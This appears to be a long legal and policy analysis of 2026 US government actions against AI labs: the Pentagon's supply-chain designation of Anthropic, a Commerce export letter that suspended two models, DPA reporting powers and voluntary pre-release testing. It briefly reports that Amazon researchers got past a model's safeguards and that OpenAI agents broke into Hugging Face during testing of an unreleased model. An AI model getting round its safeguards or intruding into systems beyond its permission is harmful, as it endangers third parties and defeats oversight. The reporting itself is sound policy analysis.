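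The administration opposed Anthropic's request for a full-court rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing requires the votes of a majority of the active judges. Anthropic can also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

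Congress has done little. When Hegseth made the designation, he sent six identical letters to congressional committees. The letters lacked a discussion of milder measures, and the committees did not ask for one. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, but that would not settle whether the Pentagon may exclude a lab over its terms. A simple amendment could, for example by adding the word "adversary" to section 4713 or stating that openly disclosed restrictions can count as a risk.

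### A reliability rule or a penalty for refusing

The government's concern is serious. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it will work, and no test covers every request an officer might make under pressure. Michael also said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose this, it would be a poor arrangement for a war. Katsas concluded that the President and the Secretary must weigh the danger of a model that stops working against the danger of one that picks the wrong target.

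That conclusion supports the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor, which Anthropic never disputed. The harder question is why the Pentagon needed a power meant to counter sabotage to do so. The Pentagon answered that ending its own contracts would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a lab could argue that its ordinary commercial model is one, so that rule may not have been enough to keep Claude out.

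The Pentagon could have addressed the fear of a sudden refusal with milder measures. It could have added a clause barring contractors from using Claude in combat systems, or kept an installed version it had already tested and declined any update it did not trust. Officials may have had good reasons for rejecting these options, but both statutes required them to consider alternatives, and the record in California contains no sign that they did.

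The reliability argument also applies to every lab, since all of them train refusals into their models. If refusals alone make a model too risky for military work, the Pentagon should have excluded OpenAI, which has kept full discretion over its filters. Instead, it signed a contract with OpenAI. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

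Critics fear that a law against sabotage has become a way to punish companies for refusing the government's terms. Seventeen former senior national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, raised this concern in a brief supporting a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon announced its decision before supplying its reasons, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

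The critics have the stronger argument about how the Pentagon behaved, but their case is weaker on whether it may insist on its terms. A lab has no right to a defence contract on conditions the Pentagon dislikes. But if the government had only wanted a more reliable supplier, it would have had little reason to tell defence contractors to stop all business with the old one.

### Pressure on other labs

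Excluding a lab gives the government access only if it frightens that lab or its rivals into changing their terms. Lin thought officials meant to make a public example of Anthropic for other AI companies and defence contractors.

The threat is effective because the possible loss is much larger than the contract in dispute. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions in 2026 alone. Most of the loss would come from private customers who sell to the government or might want to someday. A lab deciding whether to refuse a clause therefore has to consider the risk to its whole business. Its investors do too, and some of Anthropic's contacted the company with concerns.

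The evidence that exclusion changed other labs' behaviour is weaker. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of the ban, but such deals take longer to negotiate, and Hegseth had already said that the other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. Commercial interest alone might explain the deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some people who build rival models saw a threat to their own companies too.

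Despite the pressure, Anthropic itself had not accepted the clause when it asked for a rehearing in October. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown between April and June, but Lin gave those figures little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The exclusion still in force is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced, so a lab that refuses today risks its defence business and perhaps its reputation, but not necessarily its civilian customers. The larger threat would return if the Ninth Circuit reversed Lin.

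The September ruling also affects labs that have already signed. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't cover refusals trained into a model, but under Katsas's reading, training a model to refuse is a form of manipulation that can justify exclusion. A lab that accepted all the Pentagon's terms could still be designated a supply-chain risk if its model refused a lawful request and the Secretary found the refusal dangerous. The former officials warned that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The Pentagon may never use the power that way, but labs now have a reason to consider its reaction when deciding what their next models should refuse.

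## Can export controls decide who may use a model?

In practice, export controls have already decided who may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could let any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Access returned in stages over the next 18 days, starting with organisations the government had approved. Whether Commerce had the legal power to do this remains unsettled, because it withdrew the order before any court ruled.

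Export controls cannot make a lab serve the Pentagon, but they can cut off so many of its other customers that the lab has good reason to offer the government something in return for easing them.

### The rules before June

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers civilian products and know-how that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Nearly everything made in the United States is subject to the regulations, but most of it needs no licence for most destinations. An exporter needs one if the item is on a control list for that destination, or if the regulations restrict the buyer or the intended use.

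Releasing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents aren't considered foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects people on temporary visas.

BIS normally adds controls by publishing a rule. When it wants to act faster, it can send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has used these letters for chips, including letters to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The chip letters usually concerned particular Chinese buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often came before broader public restrictions.

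Only one published rule has ever controlled the weights of a model. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry only on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, although several commentators in June thought it had already been removed. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce decided to restrict Anthropic's models, but it covered copies of the weights, not people using a model over the internet.

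### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, the filtered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved it, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both accounts could be true if different offices were talking to the company.

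Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and describes the next 24 hours as a scramble.

In the letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

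The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and the foreign staff of its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that it applied even to foreign staff who only used a sales tool that sent requests to Fable 5 in the background.

#### Different accounts of the trigger

Anthropic and the administration agree that someone got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much that mattered. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration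 asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case the bypassed model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has published no evidence that contradicts them.

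The press reported a different explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. Even so, this explanation fits Lutnick's stated ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, better than the public argument about a software bypass does.

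#### How it ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued daily.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also kept the right to change the requirements, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government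 trusted the people who would use it.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also announced four undertakings:

- Government testers would get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside them.
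- The company would quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on hostile users before publication.
- It would set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It would work with the government and other labs on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the letter probably did not prompt all of them. None concerns mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which the company had refused the Pentagon.

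### Virginia, Toronto and San Francisco

The legal dispute is about what a lab exports when somebody uses its model. Suppose a lab keeps its weights on a server in Virginia. A Canadian customer in Toronto asks the model a question and receives an answer. A Canadian engineer with a temporary visa works on the model at the lab's office in San Francisco.

BIS addressed remote access to software long before anyone sold access to a language model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. One opinion, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reasoned that a company renting out computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies based their compliance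 on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

How export controls apply to the engineer depends on the job. An engineer who opens the model's weights has received the technology itself, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, regards the weights as the cleanest fit for export control. One who only types questions into the finished model learns no more about how it works than the customer in Toronto does.

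| Event | Under the earlier opinions and rules | Under the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay in Virginia and only Americans in the United States use the model | No export | No licence needed |
| The Toronto customer sends a prompt and reads the answer | No export of the model | Licence needed |
| The San Francisco engineer sends the same prompt | No deemed export of the model | Licence needed |
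| The San Francisco engineer opens the weights | Probably a deemed export to Canada, but normally no licence needed | Licence needed |
| The lab copies the weights to a server in Toronto | An export to Canada, but normally no licence needed | Licence needed |

The last two rows assume that nobody enforces the 2025 control on weights, as was the case in June. The letter's reference to "any destination worldwide" also seems to cover an American who takes a laptop to Toronto. Public discussion, including Anthropic's statement, focused on foreign nationals and largely left this out.

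Commerce could defend treating a prompt as an export by arguing that a user can extract the model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that BIS has long held that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Comparing prompts to object code is fair for one customer asking ordinary questions, but less convincing for a company that sends millions of prompts to copy the model. A narrower letter could have named such companies.

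Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat the model's answers as the export. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for the customer in Toronto, that code might be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool, and it would certainly have crossed the border. This theory avoids the question of remote access, but it justifies controlling only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

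### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations.

Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required, so the letter had a sound basis in speed and form. But this power applies to technology the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce's 2018 request for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI is thin support for a control on two named products, because it concerned a whole field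 and came eight years earlier.

Section 4817 also requires the government to consider whether a control would limit the spread of the technology abroad. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could do everything in the Amazon report, restricting Fable 5 might do little to limit the spread of those capabilities. The government could answer that it was worried about what else Fable 5 might do once someone had bypassed its filters.

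Section 744.22(b) requires less of the government. It covers "any item" subject to the regulations, listed or not, and lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and a few other countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities provided public evidence for that concern. The power covers diversion as well as direct sales, so a letter can in principle restrict exports to a friendly country if goods sent there tend to end up in China.

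That reasoning is hard to extend to every foreign person. The rule names particular countries and users, and a requirement that covers a nurse in Lisbon and Anthropic's own Canadian staff is no longer about "specific" exports. Lutnick could fairly say that a nationality check at login would not stop a Chinese intelligence officer with a false identity, but that argument would equally justify a worldwide ban on almost any American online service that a spy might find useful. Section 744.22 also does not settle whether remote use is an export at all.

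BIS had a narrower rule, Section 744.6 of the regulations, which restricts the goods and services Americans may provide to support foreign military intelligence. An order based on it could have barred Anthropic from serving those users even if a prompt is not an export, but it would not have applied to ordinary customers in allied countries.

A lawsuit might have failed despite the weaknesses in Lutnick's grounds. The 2018 act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Courts rarely accept the first argument. A lab facing an export letter is therefore in a worse legal position than one facing a supply-chain designation, where Judge Lin could examine the Pentagon's file and ask whether its reasons were sound.

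### Is a model speech?

A constitutional challenge would probably rely on the First Amendment, and the nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export strong encryption software. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the government had allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same code. A federal district judge upheld that decision, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it.

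Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had more success challenging the controls on an encryption program he wanted to publish and discuss. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It struck down the licensing scheme because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and little judicial oversight. The full court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were valid.

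Hoefer writes that the policy debates after these cases settled that the government can control intangible code. The courts, however, left good authority for treating source code as speech and no final appellate ruling on how far the government may license it.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program was. People don't read them to learn ideas, and the Ninth Circuit panel was careful not to extend its reasoning to all software. A model's answers are easier to defend, since people do read them and Americans have some right to receive information. But a government lawyer would argue that the letter restricted a service with dangerous abilities, regardless of what its answers contained.

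Bernstein's argument about discretion fits the June letter much more closely. Lutnick set no criteria and no end date, and Anthropic said he gave it no specific details of the security concern. If a court accepted that a public chatbot involves protected speech, a licensing scheme of that kind would be hard to uphold. BIS's exemption for published software, which covers software that anyone can obtain, might also help a future lab. Harvard Law Review calls it a plausible way out for Anthropic. That seems optimistic for Fable 5, since the public could use the model but could never obtain a copy.

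### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers in Canada who relied on Anthropic's models. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

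Legion argued that the order went beyond every statute Commerce could rely on, and it also invoked the major questions doctrine. It cited a law that stops the President from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". That limit would have helped only if the government had relied on those powers, because the export statute has no equivalent. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. This is typical of short-lived orders, which the government can withdraw before a judge examines them and later justify new orders with the same legal theory.

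### The missing statute and the November rule

Congress already had a bill on remote access before the June letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences for foreign remote access to controlled items. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that this power would depend on a finding that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. In December 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The legislation had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session of Congress ends in January.

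BIS had supported the bill, yet in June the Commerce Department acted as if it already had the power. The inconsistency would help a plaintiff rhetorically, but it is only modest legal evidence that the department lacked the power, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm authority they believe they have, and courts give little weight to bills that fail.

The administration went further without waiting for Congress. A new rule, in force from 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop such companies from renting, in third countries, chips they could not import. The rule restricts the chips, which are plainly exports, and treats a later change in how a data centre uses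 them as a new transfer. This makes its legal basis firmer than the June letter's, though WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule.

The November rule concerns people who rent chips to train or run models, so the customer in Toronto can still send prompts. The rule also removed the 2025 entry for weights, which left no item on the control list written for frontier models. Commerce would need another letter or a new rule to restrict a frontier model. No letter to another lab had become public by early December, but BIS does not publish these letters, and a lab that received one might have reasons to keep quiet.

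### Was the order justified?

The best argument for acting quickly is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with filters. If Amazon had found the first sign of a general failure in those filters, a few days of delay might have given hostile states a serious weapon. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the sympathetic reading, in which an official stops the export first and argues about the technical merits afterwards. Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss as a rival's sabotage because Amazon profits when Anthropic does well, although the two companies also compete. A writer in Lawfare faults Anthropic for brushing off the government's concerns when officials passed them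 on.

Those points are a better argument for a pause of a few days than for the order Lutnick issued. He set no deadline for reviewing it and, as far as the public record shows, no standard Anthropic had to meet to get its models back. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault, and cut off people who were using the models to repair software.

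The government also did not restrict comparable models. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, officials ought to have applied them to many other labs' models. Hoefer describes the underlying disagreement as one between two approaches. The first controls a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, and on Anthropic's evidence the reported bypass added nothing. The second controls a dangerous ability wherever it appears, even if others already have it. Commerce never said which approach it was taking. It could defend the letter on the second, but then it should have written to OpenAI too.

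The export order singled out Anthropic, so it was bound to look like punishment. The company was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that his department had been right to expel it. But Commerce settled the matter in under three weeks, which would be unusual if it were retaliating. Its conduct is consistent with real alarm and poor preparation. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more broadly that the directive made compulsory the review that Trump's executive order of 2 June had promised would be voluntary. Amodei had argued in June that government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism, and the June order had neither.

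### What the government can get this way

Lutnick chose which organisations would get Mythos 5 first, without ordering Anthropic to supply anything. For two weeks, a private letter from a cabinet secretary had an effect close to rationing under the DPA, without the findings that the Act requires for the civilian market. Anthropic also promised computing power for government research, which the government might otherwise have needed a rated order to get.

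Anthropic was under pressure partly because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks before, at a valuation above $900 billion, and a worldwide shutdown with no end date is hard to explain to investors. A lab with mostly American customers and no planned listing could hold out longer.

The letter never prohibited Americans at home from using the models. They lost access partly because Anthropic could not check users' nationality during use. A lab that verified its users' status could keep its domestic customers and lose only the foreign ones, but it would have to ask everyone for identity documents. These checks would also make a future order less disruptive, and so perhaps easier for a government to issue.

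The episode does not show that Commerce could use a letter to get the Pentagon an "any lawful use" clause. The cited grounds concern foreign access, so an official who withheld a licence until a lab dropped its limits on domestic surveillance would be using the power for an unrelated purpose. The lab could bring the kind of constitutional claim that succeeded before Judge Lin, and the 2018 act's exemption from ordinary review does not clearly prevent this. But it would need evidence of the official's motive. In the Pentagon dispute, that evidence came from social media posts and a memo complaining about the press, and a more careful official would leave less of it.

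## Can the government demand information or early testing without buying?

The government can demand information, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President require reports from almost any company. The government has no equally clear power to make a lab hand over an unreleased model for testing. Since June 2026 it has asked for such models under a voluntary scheme, and no leading lab has publicly refused.

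### The power to require reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require companies to keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony. These powers can be used to administer or enforce the Act and, since 2003, to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The second purpose makes the section useful against a lab, because the government doesn't need to have ordered anything from the company. The Commerce Department has long used the section for compulsory surveys of industries that supply the military.

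Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. A company may ask for confidential treatment, which prevents disclosure unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Wilful refusal carries the same modest penalties as disobeying a rated order, and a court can hold a company in contempt for defying a subpoena.

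Under section 705, the power lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, so a lapse this December might not end it. However, a lab could point out that section 705 is itself among the provisions due to expire.

### Biden's reporting requirement

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied section 705 to labs. It directed Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to describe their training runs and how they protected them from interference. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were guarded, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

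Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At that speed, a training run would pass 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, but real runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum.

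Commerce began requiring reports in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make them quarterly. Companies would have reported any activity above the thresholds, including anything planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It reasoned that defence contractors would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how safe and reliable the models were.

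Critics objected that Biden was using a law about production to regulate the safety of products the government was not buying. The 2003 wording about industry studies is a fair defense of a one-off survey, but it is less convincing for a permanent duty to report test results, which looks more like supervision than study. Others complained that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a better-designed model can do more with less computing power.

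A lab could also have argued that the reports were compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. But those reports were public and dealt with contested opinions. A confidential report on whether a model can break into a computer is closer to the factual information that regulators routinely collect.

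No court ruled on any of this. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposed rule never became final.

The revocation removed Biden's instruction to Commerce but left section 705 intact, so any President could issue a similar order. A demand for reports would probably survive a challenge, since Congress plainly granted the power to collect information. A government that wanted to test the model itself would have to rely on the section's wording on inspecting "property". A lawyer could argue that weights on a server are property and that running tests on them is an inspection. Nobody has tried this, and Biden's order asked only for the results of tests that the labs ran themselves.

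### The order of 2 June 2026

In Executive Order 14409, Trump asks labs to cooperate and judges models by their capabilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop, with advice from other officials, a classified process for benchmarking models, which means scoring them on a standard set of tasks. The benchmarks measure "advanced cyber capabilities", so on the order's wording a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

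The NSA's director, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary part of the scheme, a lab can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two then choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model early.

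The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. A lab that plans to keep a model for its own staff has no release date to count back from. This is a large gap because internal models can also do damage. In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, and the incident began with tests of an unreleased model.

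Under the order, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The export letter that shut down Fable 5 ten days later therefore broke no term of the order, even if it went against the order's spirit. The order also gives labs no rights they can enforce in court.

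The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, that cleared agencies make the final decision, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

### What the labs hand over

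Labs were lending models to the government before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its tests cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. The administration pushed out a new director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that officials disliked his past ties to Anthropic.

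The White House finished the June order's voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that even unclassified material is not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the details below come from people who attended the briefings.

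The arrangement has no official list of members. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft and several smaller firms.

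Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a framework for closed models (those with unpublished weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework clearly defines neither of these two qualities. Under the framework, labs should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who uses them. "Employees" have limited access, which Nolan takes to include the lab's own staff. That would make the review a partial pause on internal use. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency runs the review.

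The exclusion of open models leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered them. Smaller American developers fear the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

The June order lets officials share the benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives the public no right to see them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good. The case for secrecy is stronger for the hacking tasks than for the rules on who takes part and who sees the results, because published tasks could help attackers or let a lab train its model to pass.

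### GPT-5.6 and the staged release

In June, the administration asked OpenAI for more than testing. At its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites The Information's report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI also agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

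The framework did not exist yet, and the June order mentions only labs and officials working together to choose trusted partners. If Altman described the arrangement accurately, the government could veto each early customer during those two weeks. That would have amounted to a licensing system with no legal basis or written standard, and it needed neither because OpenAI had agreed.

The timing makes it hard to accept that OpenAI agreed freely. Fable 5 had by then been offline for two weeks, so OpenAI could see how an export letter had affected a competitor. Staggering its own launch meant a 13-day delay.

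### Does a voluntary scheme stay voluntary?

The administration presents the scheme as cooperation. The June order declares a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" and criticises "overly burdensome regulation". Officials can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted testing in 2024, when nobody was threatening to take their models off the market.

Labs have their own reasons to take part. Government testers have classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work, and a lab that has submitted its model is in a better position if something later goes wrong. Altman called the review of Astra, a later OpenAI model, productive. He said it was not mandatory, "But we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He also expects cooperation with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to matter more as models improve. Anthropic's participation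 is also part of a settlement, since the company promised the government expanded early access when it got Fable 5 back.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's approach. The comparison is partly fair, because labs under Biden's order knew the threshold and what they had to report, and the order didn't let officials delay a release. In 2026 labs have no formal duty, but they cannot know what will happen if they decline.

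Testing would probably continue without any threat, as it did before June. Staged release seems different, because it loses a lab customers and revenue, and the only known case came while a rival's model was shut down. No lab has publicly declined a review since, so we can only guess what would happen if one did.

Courts can treat a government request as an order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state official may not use threats of regulatory action to make companies punish or suppress someone else's speech. A lab could rely on that case only if releasing a model counts as speech, and it would need evidence of a threat. A company that has agreed to every request also has little reason to sue.

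### A different kind of voluntary promise

The accord that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September does not give the government a testing role. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an outside auditor and a board committee. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Officials may learn something from the audits, but the auditors work for the companies.

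### Bills that would make testing compulsory

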